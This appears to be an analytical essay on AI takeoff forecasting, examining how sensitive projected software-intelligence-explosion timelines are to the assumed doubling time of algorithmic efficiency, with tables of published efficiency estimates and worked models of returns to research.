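# How Sensitive Projected AI Takeoff Speed Is to the Assumed Doubling Time of Algorithmic Efficiency

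## What does it mean for a takeoff forecast to be sensitive to an efficiency rate?

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea that this period might be short to I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field still divided over whether and when an intelligence explosion could happen.

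The kind of takeoff that forecasters model most often needs no new hardware. Suppose a company has AI systems that can do everything its researchers do. Better software lets the same computers run more of these systems, or better ones. This enlarges the research workforce, which then improves the software further. If the resulting acceleration sustains itself with compute (the stock of computing power) held fixed, modellers call it a software intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's. Such companies now employ thousands. Software improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which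 works against the acceleration.

Forecasters care about the length of takeoff because many of the ways a society could respond to it are slow. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and administer them one patient at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. Nearly all of this would have to happen before a four-month takeoff, but some of it could wait for evidence if takeoff lasted four years. The question has also become less remote. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

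### What the rate measures, and in what units

Software here means every source of AI progress other than more compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and scaffolding (programs around a model that, for instance, let it use tools). Algorithmic efficiency is the easiest part to measure. Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a test score, record how much compute the best methods need to reach it, and measure again later. If the amount has halved, efficiency has doubled, and the time between the two measurements is the doubling time. Researchers can measure the compute needed to train a system or the compute needed to run one. With the same compute, more efficient running lets a developer run more copies of a system, while more efficient training can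 produce a more capable one.

Some progress gives AI new capabilities rather than reducing the compute it needs. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation, and it is hard to say how much compute that was worth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts such gains into equivalent efficiency gains, so a new capability "doubles" software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. Ord argues that a model that tracks only efficiency describes an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and gives something like a lower bound on what might happen.

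Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Tom Davidson used this measure in an early attempt to simulate takeoff in detail, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation in training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

The literature gives efficiency rates in several units, which are easily converted. If the doubling time is 9 months, efficiency doubles 12/9, or 1.33, times a year, so it grows each year by a factor of 2 to the power 1.33, or about 2.5. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.92, which is the rate in log points per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this unit. The base-ten logarithm is 0.40, which is the rate in orders of magnitude per year, so a tenfold gain takes about two and a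 half years.

| Doubling time (months) | Multiple per year | Log points per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2^(12/T) | 8.32/T | 3.61/T |
| 3 | 16 | 2.77 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Log points are convenient because halving the doubling time doubles a rate expressed in them, whereas it squares the yearly multiple. They are also easy to misread, since 0.92 log points is growth of about 152% a year, not 92%. The choice of unit also changes how large a disagreement looks. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of the efficiency rate are an order of magnitude apart in log points. Rates of 0.1 and 1.0 log points, for example, look much closer as yearly multiples (1.1 and 2.7) than as doubling times (about seven years and about eight months).

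### Returns to research

A doubling time measured today reflects today's research effort. After automation, research effort grows as the software improves, and later doubling times depend on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

Forethought explains this with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware holds two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AIs need three months for the six, and four AIs need four and a half months for the eighteen. The workforce doubles every time and progress still slows down. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later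 one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, by which point efficiency in the toy model has become infinite. (In reality, physical limits would intervene first.)

In the slowing case, r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.7. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much research as the last but the workforce has also doubled, so the pace stays constant.

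Software can still improve a lot while its progress is slowing. Forethought calculates that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. So how long takeoff lasts depends on the starting pace as well as on r.

### Three measures of sensitivity

In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain that modellers often confuse uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, with sensitivity analysis, which identifies the uncertain inputs that cause it.

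A very common way to measure a forecast's sensitivity to an input is to move that input from a low value to a high one, leave the others at their central values, and see how far the forecast moves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an example from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. Changing a single parameter, which controls whether growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete speeds up over time, could move the model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

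Results like this are easy to interpret because only one input has changed. But Saltelli and colleagues calculate that, with ten inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. That matters if, for example, a fast efficiency rate and a high r together have an effect that neither has alone.

The elasticity of takeoff time with respect to an input is the percentage by which takeoff time changes when the input changes by one percent. Using percentages allows comparisons between inputs in different units, such as a doubling time in months and a pure number like r. In a rough calculation in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, effective compute has to grow by four orders of magnitude and grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff takes eight years. Software contributes only about 0.13 of that 0.5, and the rest comes from better chips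 and more spending. Doubling the software rate would raise the total to about 0.63 and shorten takeoff by about a fifth, to a little over six years. If software were the only thing improving, the same change would cut the time in half. However, elasticities describe small changes around one point, and they can mislead near a threshold such as r = 1, where a small change in an input can determine whether progress speeds up or dies away.

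The remaining measure starts from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller runs the model thousands of times with every input drawn at random from an assumed range. The outputs have some variance, and the first-order Sobol index gives the share of it that belongs to one input. For an input x and an output Y,

S = 1 − E[Var(Y | x)] / Var(Y).

The index for an input x is the fraction of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if x were fixed. To calculate it, we fix x at one value, let everything else vary, measure the remaining variance of Y, and average the result over all the values x might take. Tadepalli obtains an index of 0.45 for the efficiency rate, so learning that rate exactly would be expected to remove 45% of the variance in whether progress accelerates. The indices of separate inputs usually add up to less than one because some of the variance comes from inputs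 acting in combination.

A Sobol index depends on both how strongly the model responds to an input and how uncertain that input is. Suppose takeoff time in a model is proportional to input A and to the cube of input B, so the model responds much more strongly to B. If the highest plausible value of A is 10 times the lowest, but the highest plausible value of B is only 1.5 times the lowest, then A can change takeoff time by a factor of 10 and B by a factor of about 3.4. If both ranges have the same shape on a logarithmic scale, A accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance in the logarithm of takeoff time. If researchers then measure A as precisely as B, the model stays the same but A's share falls to a tenth.

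A Sobol index is therefore only as informative as the ranges assumed for the inputs. In its main simulation, Forethought fixes the recent doubling time of software at three months. A Sobol analysis of that simulation would give this doubling time an index of zero, however much it affects takeoff speed, because an input that doesn't vary can't explain any variance.

All of these methods require a decision about what to hold fixed, which is harder for efficiency rates because r depends on them. A simple way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If the true efficiency rate is a third lower than people thought, and their figure for research input is right, their estimate of r should also fall by a third, possibly from above 1 to below it. Lowering only the efficiency rate in a forecast makes takeoff slower, but lowering r as well may eliminate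 the acceleration.

### Different starts, ends and outputs

Forecasts also differ in what they count as takeoff. METR uses "timelines" for the time until AI can automate research and "takeoff" for the time from then to superintelligence and beyond. Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls this threshold fairly arbitrary, but a few one-off successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI.

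| Model | Start | End | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020 | AI could readily automate 100% | Calendar years |
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research, with compute fixed | Effective limits of software | Chance that several years of AI progress fit into one year or into four months |
| AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Calendar years between milestones |
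| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast as today | Calendar time |
| Tadepalli | Partial automation, which never becomes complete | None | Share of simulations in which acceleration sustains itself |

The definition of even a single milestone can change. The AI Futures Project now defines its automated coder as an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. Its endpoint, superintelligence, is demanding because the AI must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

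These differences make it hard to compare sensitivities across models. Suppose software's doubling time is twice as long as assumed and r stays fixed. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. With a doubling time of 9 months, the same formula gives about 34 months. The output of Tadepalli's model does not change, because it is a chance of acceleration and isn't measured in time. Forethought's result lies in between because it measures progress in years at the recent pace. A longer doubling time slows the simulated takeoff but also reduces the amount of improvement that counts as a year of progress, and the two effects partly cancel.

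## How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve, and how far do the estimates disagree?

Both doubling times in that comparison, 4.5 months and 9 months, are within the range researchers have measured, as are some much longer ones. Part of the disagreement is statistical uncertainty, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things: the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, the compute needed to run one, or the price customers pay.

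### Training, running and paying

A takeoff model uses the efficiency rate to calculate how much research labour a fixed stock of computers can supply. The efficiency of inference, which is running a model after training, measures this most directly. Tadepalli therefore calls inference efficiency the ideal measure and gives it the largest weight when pooling four published rates into one distribution.

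Better training helps less directly. If a developer uses it to get a more capable model, it improves the quality of the AI researchers rather than their number. If the developer instead trains an equally capable model with less compute, that model will usually be smaller and so take less compute to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model's size is roughly proportional to the compute needed to run it and to the square root of the compute needed to train it. Cutting training compute to a quarter therefore only halves the compute needed to run the model. If training efficiency doubled every 8 months and nothing else improved, inference efficiency would double every 16 months.

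In practice, developers also work on inference directly. One way is to train a fairly small model on far more data than would be best if only training compute mattered. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put frontier models at up to 100 times past that point. Each later use of the model then takes less compute, but training takes more, and that extra compute would be harder to find in a takeoff with compute held fixed.

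Prices are an even less direct measure of the software progress that a takeoff model takes as input. They fall when software improves, but also when chips get cheaper, competition reduces profit margins, or a company sells at a loss.

### Training efficiency

Much of the later work on language models starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, using results from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The newer models were better partly because they were bigger and had learned from more data. To separate this from better algorithms, Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

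L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date of publication, so that a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015. Fitting this to the data gives a doubling time for effective size, T_N, and one for effective data, T_D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up:

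1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months. The estimated doubling time from the real data is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that did well at predicting results excluded from the fit. Versions in which the exponents α and β could change did nearly as well. A change in the exponents means an improvement that grows with model size, so one can barely distinguish such improvements from steady progress at every scale using their data.

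The method came from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image classification, which estimated a doubling time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had used a more direct method in 2020. According to Ho and colleagues, they reimplemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. This implies that efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

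The language-model figure may be too fast. It implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that models trained with more compute also tend to use it more efficiently, and that correcting for this correlation may reduce the estimated gain by about an order of magnitude. The total gain would still be about 2,200-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen only from about 9 months to about 12.

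*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar rate from a different kind of data. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The paper models this length as a product of compute and algorithms, and infers that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, a doubling every 6.6 months. But this estimate depends on the paper's assumption that compute spent on experiments drives algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, which makes the estimate awkward to use in a model of such an explosion.

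Ho and colleagues also leave out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it or getting it to reason step by step. Counting those methods, software efficiency has probably doubled more often than once every 8.4 months.

### Inference efficiency and falling prices

Outsiders can see what a company charges for its models but rarely know how much compute it uses to answer a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each model used on a benchmark. They counted tokens because a model that reasons at length can have a low price per token and still cost a lot per answer. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of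 the price from the model's score and the date, so the coefficient on the date measures how fast the price of achieving a given score falls.

Among the models that offered the best value at the time, prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Profit margins on these models should be small, because a seller who charges much more than the hardware costs will lose customers to others selling the same model. The researchers then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a gain of roughly threefold a year. For GPQA Diamond, Tadepalli gives the rate as 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), which is a doubling time of 7.1 months (4.4 to 19).

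This estimate comes closest to measuring the input a takeoff model requires, but its interval is wide and it covers only a year and a half of data. It also depends on which AI models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues added models that were not the best value, the estimated price decline was only a little over half as fast. The estimate varied even more with performance level, from a 31-fold fall in prices a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores to a 1.7-fold fall for those in the lowest.

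In September 2026, a much faster estimate appeared in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026) wrote that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, with a trend that starts in 2023.

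These are raw prices. Dividing by the same 1.3 to account for hardware would still leave a tenfold yearly fall, but no one has adjusted for profit margins. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. Nils Lehr objects in a comment on the article that AI companies also use investors' money to sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain some of the fall.

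The quick early drop matters because a takeoff starts with AI systems that have only just reached the level of human researchers. If the cause is a disappearing price premium, the drop is irrelevant to takeoff, since a developer running AI researchers on its own computers pays only the cost of running them. If the cause is technical, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster at the start than a threefold yearly gain would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also found faster drops at higher scores among open-weight models, which carry little premium, so at least some of the early drop is probably technical.

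### Gains that depend on scale

All of these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly. By definition, compute does not grow quickly during a software intelligence explosion, and some algorithms are very useful only with a lot of compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models, changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). They recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings together gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, the LSTM, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

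They then trained models of different sizes. Language models were usually LSTMs before the transformer, the design behind today's models, appeared in 2017. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage. By contrast, the components researchers have added to transformers since 2017 gave about the same saving at every size tested.

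Extending these trends to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352-fold. "Chinchilla" scaling, a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, contributed another 3.7-fold, and its benefit also depends on scale. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed 3,360/(352 × 3.7), or about 2.6-fold, which is one doubling every eight years from 2012 to 2023.

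An efficiency gain that depends on scale can look like steady progress even when nobody is inventing anything. For example, a new algorithm's advantage over an old one might double with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the measured advantage would grow by about 50% a year, and it would stop growing if compute did. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Successive transformers seem to become steadily more efficient when compared with an LSTM, but the same models may show hardly any improvement over the first transformer.

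*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms but gain little until someone built more data centres. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute made those worth looking for. If compute were fixed, they might look for other kinds.

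It would be a mistake to conclude that software at fixed compute doubles only every eight years. For one thing, the leftover 2.6-fold gain excludes most progress in data. Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for data selection too uncertain to include. Patel and Han measured that part by training models with each year's public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, a doubling every 13 months without any increase in scale. (Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may help large models less, because they have room to learn from almost anything.)

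Also, a takeoff with fixed compute would still begin with the largest computing clusters ever built, so an algorithm that works best at that scale could deliver its benefit straight away. Only the extra benefit from later growth in compute would be lost. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this loss is small if companies compare each new model with their previous one, as he guesses they do. He illustrates the method with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold. To find the gain at fixed compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations, then repeat the comparison. If the 2025 algorithms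 would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction lengthens the company's estimated doubling time from 7 months to 9.

The LSTM comparison produces a far bigger distortion because its baseline is old and compute grew by many orders of magnitude in between. I find Davidson's argument persuasive for comparisons a year apart, but it depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the figures that would show whether the guess is right.

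### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these estimates end in 2023 or 2025, and progress in pretraining seems to have sped up since. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predict text before any further training. It uses log-perplexity, which is the prediction error L in the scaling law above, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76.

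Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in effective compute would instead make the error fall more and more slowly as it approached its minimum.

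This does not translate into a doubling time for algorithms. The conversion depends on E, the error that no model can remove. If the removable part of the error shrinks in proportion to effective compute to the power −0.15, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that effective compute has grown about 3-fold if E is zero, but about 21-fold if E is 0.5. Effective compute also includes physical compute, so a company that trains a much bigger model with the same algorithms will also see its error fall.

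A backlog of delayed improvements may explain much of the recent acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used compute it already had. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. It fits the earlier part of the record, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although they are nearly three years apart. If a backlog explains the acceleration, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the steep part. Assuming the steep part has lasted about nine months, that average is a little under 0.05 a year,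 or about twice the earlier rate.

The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and notes that the test set is small. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, although the blog's author thinks this unlikely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with a curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. He stresses that pretraining loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. The flat years at OpenAI are therefore weak evidence about overall progress, which continued through better post-training and reasoning.

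### A range for takeoff models

The table converts each estimate to a doubling time. For sources that give only a total or a yearly gain, the conversion assumes a constant rate.

| Source | Quantity | Period | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image classification | 2012–2019 | 15 | – | Few |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, image classification | About 2012–2022 | 9 | 4–25 | Growth in scale |
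| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute, language | 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | Growth in scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues on training | Pretraining compute, all gains | 2012–2023 | 11 | – | Growth in scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues on training | Gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | About 97 | – | Leaves out most data gains |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining compute at small scale, including data | 2019–2025 | 13 | – | Few |
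| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Algorithms, inferred from task length | 2019–2025 | 6.6 | – | Depends on the model |
| Gundlach and colleagues on prices | Inference, net of hardware | 2024–2025 | 7.1 | 4.4–19 | Some margins, extra training |
| Gundlach and colleagues on prices | Raw price | 2024–2025 | 3.6–5.2 | – | Hardware, margins |
| Roodman and Bye | Raw price | 2023–2026 | 3.2 | – | Hardware, margins |

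A reasonable central range for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is 6 to 12 months, or a two- to fourfold gain each year. The main estimates for pretraining and for inference both fall between 7 and 9 months, but their agreement is limited evidence because they have wide intervals and measure different things. Correcting for selection in the data or for growth in scale moves the estimate towards 12 months, while counting improvements made after pretraining moves it towards 6.

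The wider range is 3 to 24 months. Raw prices imply a doubling time of about three months, and Forethought uses the same figure for software as a whole. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and the acceleration of 2026 makes such rates easier to believe. At the slow end, the interval for inference reaches 19 months and the interval for image classification reaches 25. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that all the innovations since 2012 together improved efficiency less than 100-fold when compute is low, which means a doubling time of at least 20 months. The range excludes the eight-year figure because that figure leaves out most of the progress in data and all of the benefit that new algorithms would bring at the scale where a takeoff would start.

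## How does the doubling time set the length of a projected takeoff?

Calculating the length of a takeoff from any of these doubling times requires a rule for how the pace of software progress changes as research effort grows and improvements get harder to find. Forethought adapts its rule from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Davidson described the whole model as four lines of code in an online discussion of Forethought's paper, and a reader can work through most of it by hand.

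### The law of motion

Davidson and his co-author, Tom Houlden, describe software progress after full automation with three equations:

dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = hS

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. R is research input, which combines labour, L, with the compute available for experiments, C. The third equation makes labour proportional to the level of software, which closes the feedback loop. C is held constant, as are a, b, c and h.

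The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Forethought sets it at 0.5, so doubling the labour multiplies research input by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. At Forethought's value of 0.6, doubling research input makes progress 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought's central value is 0.25, so with a fixed research input, each doubling of software would take 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as long as the one before.

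Substituting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by S, gives the growth rate of software:

g = K S^(λα − β)

The constant K combines a, b, c, h and the fixed amount of compute. The exponent of S reflects two opposing effects. When software doubles, the labour supply also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23. But further improvements become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.19. With Forethought's central values, the growth rate therefore rises by about 3.5% each time software doubles.

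*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the same effects as elasticities of dS/dt with respect to S and adds them up. Software's direct effect on its own improvement contributes 1 − β, or 0.75, and its effect through labour contributes λα, or 0.30. Progress speeds up if the total is above 1. Here it is 1.05, so the acceleration depends on a fairly small margin.

### From the law to a series of doublings

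At a growth rate of g, software takes ln 2/g to double. Comparing this time at software levels 2S and S, the constant K cancels, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Forethought rewrites this using two quantities that are easier to relate to evidence. The parallel-labour exponent, p, is λα, and the returns to research, r, are λα/β. Since β is then p/r, the ratio between successive doublings is

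q = 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The ratio q is 1 when r is 1, and at other values of r, p affects how far q is from 1. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, q is 0.966, so each doubling is 3.4% shorter than the last. The accelerating toy model of AIs writing papers had an r of about 1.7 but a p of 1, since two AIs wrote exactly twice as many papers as one. Its q was therefore 0.75, so it accelerated much faster.

The ratio q does not depend on K, and so it contains no information about how long the first doubling takes. Forethought calculates that separately:

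D = τ/f

Here τ is the recent doubling time of software and f is the initial speed-up. Forethought defines full automation as the point when AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. In the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some work. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two effects multiply the pace by about 15. Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32 for f, with a median of 8. The median is below 15 partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

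The first doubling takes D, the second takes Dq, the third takes Dq², and so on. Adding up n of them gives the length of the takeoff:

T = D(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

If q is exactly 1, the sum is nD. Ord describes a simple case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered in 1985. AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. With D at 2 years and q at 0.5, the formula gives a total that approaches four years but never reaches it, however many doublings there are.

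Chan and colleagues use the same sum for their estimate of 17 months. They include no initial speed-up, so D is the current doubling time of 4.5 months. They average published estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and they leave out experiment compute, so p is also 1.40. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and nine doublings are enough to make progress more than ten times as fast.

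That p is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model, as Ord presents it, caps the exponent at 1. If we put Forethought's p of 0.3 into Chan and colleagues' calculation and leave everything else unchanged, including r, the same tenfold acceleration takes about 40 doublings and six years. So two forecasters who agree on the doubling time and the returns to research can still differ by a factor of four on the length of takeoff.

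The sum is slightly inexact because it treats growth as constant within each doubling. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, solve the continuous version with Chan and colleagues' numbers. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months because growth speeds up during it, and software becomes infinite after 16.65 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, software becomes infinite after 19 months. The two definitions of doubling time therefore give results about 14% apart, which is small compared with the disagreement between measured rates.

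### Halving the doubling time halves the takeoff

Writing the formula out in full shows where the doubling time enters:

T = (τ/f) × (1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

The doubling time τ appears once, as a multiplier, and the rest of the expression depends only on r, p and n. If those three and the speed-up stay fixed, the length of takeoff is exactly proportional to the assumed doubling time, with an elasticity of 1. The same scaling holds in Li and colleagues' model, where improvements arrive at random times, so the date of the singularity is a probability distribution. Doubling the rate of arrival halves the time to every date in that distribution.

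With Forethought's doubling time of 3 months, a speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and an r that stays at 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Twenty doublings, which improve software about a million-fold, take 5.5 months. They would take 2.8 months if the doubling time were 1.5 months, and 11 months if it were 6. This example is not a forecast, because it ignores effective limits. In Forethought's full simulation, r falls as software approaches those limits.

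The 3-month doubling time is much shorter than most measured doubling times for algorithmic efficiency. Forethought starts from estimates of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency and shortens them to 6 to allow for improvements made after pretraining. It then halves the 6 months to 3 because it also counts gains in capability, and judges that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software.

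Shortening Ho and colleagues' interval for pretraining, 4.5 to 14.3 months, by the same overall factor gives roughly 1.6 to 5 months, so a range of 1.5 to 6 months is reasonable for the example. A modeller who counted only gains in inference efficiency could use Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 7.1 months without this conversion, and the million-fold takeoff would last 13 months.

Doubling the speed-up has the same effect on T as halving the doubling time, but Forethought's range for the speed-up is 16-fold. In the example, a speed-up of 2 gives a takeoff of 22 months, and a speed-up of 32 gives one of 1.4 months. Uncertainty about how much automation accelerates research at the start therefore changes the length of this takeoff more than the fourfold uncertainty about how fast software was improving before.

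### Near and distant targets

The effect of returns to research (r), by contrast, builds up from one doubling to the next. The first doubling takes 11 days whatever r is, but the twentieth takes nearly 12 years if r stays at 0.4, the low end of Forethought's range, and about 16 hours if it stays at 3.6, the high end.

The table gives the length of takeoff in months for three targets. In the first three columns of results, the doubling time is fixed at 3 months and r varies. In the last two, r is fixed at 1.2 and the doubling time varies.

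| Improvement in software | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 | Doubling time 1.5 months | Doubling time 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 22 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
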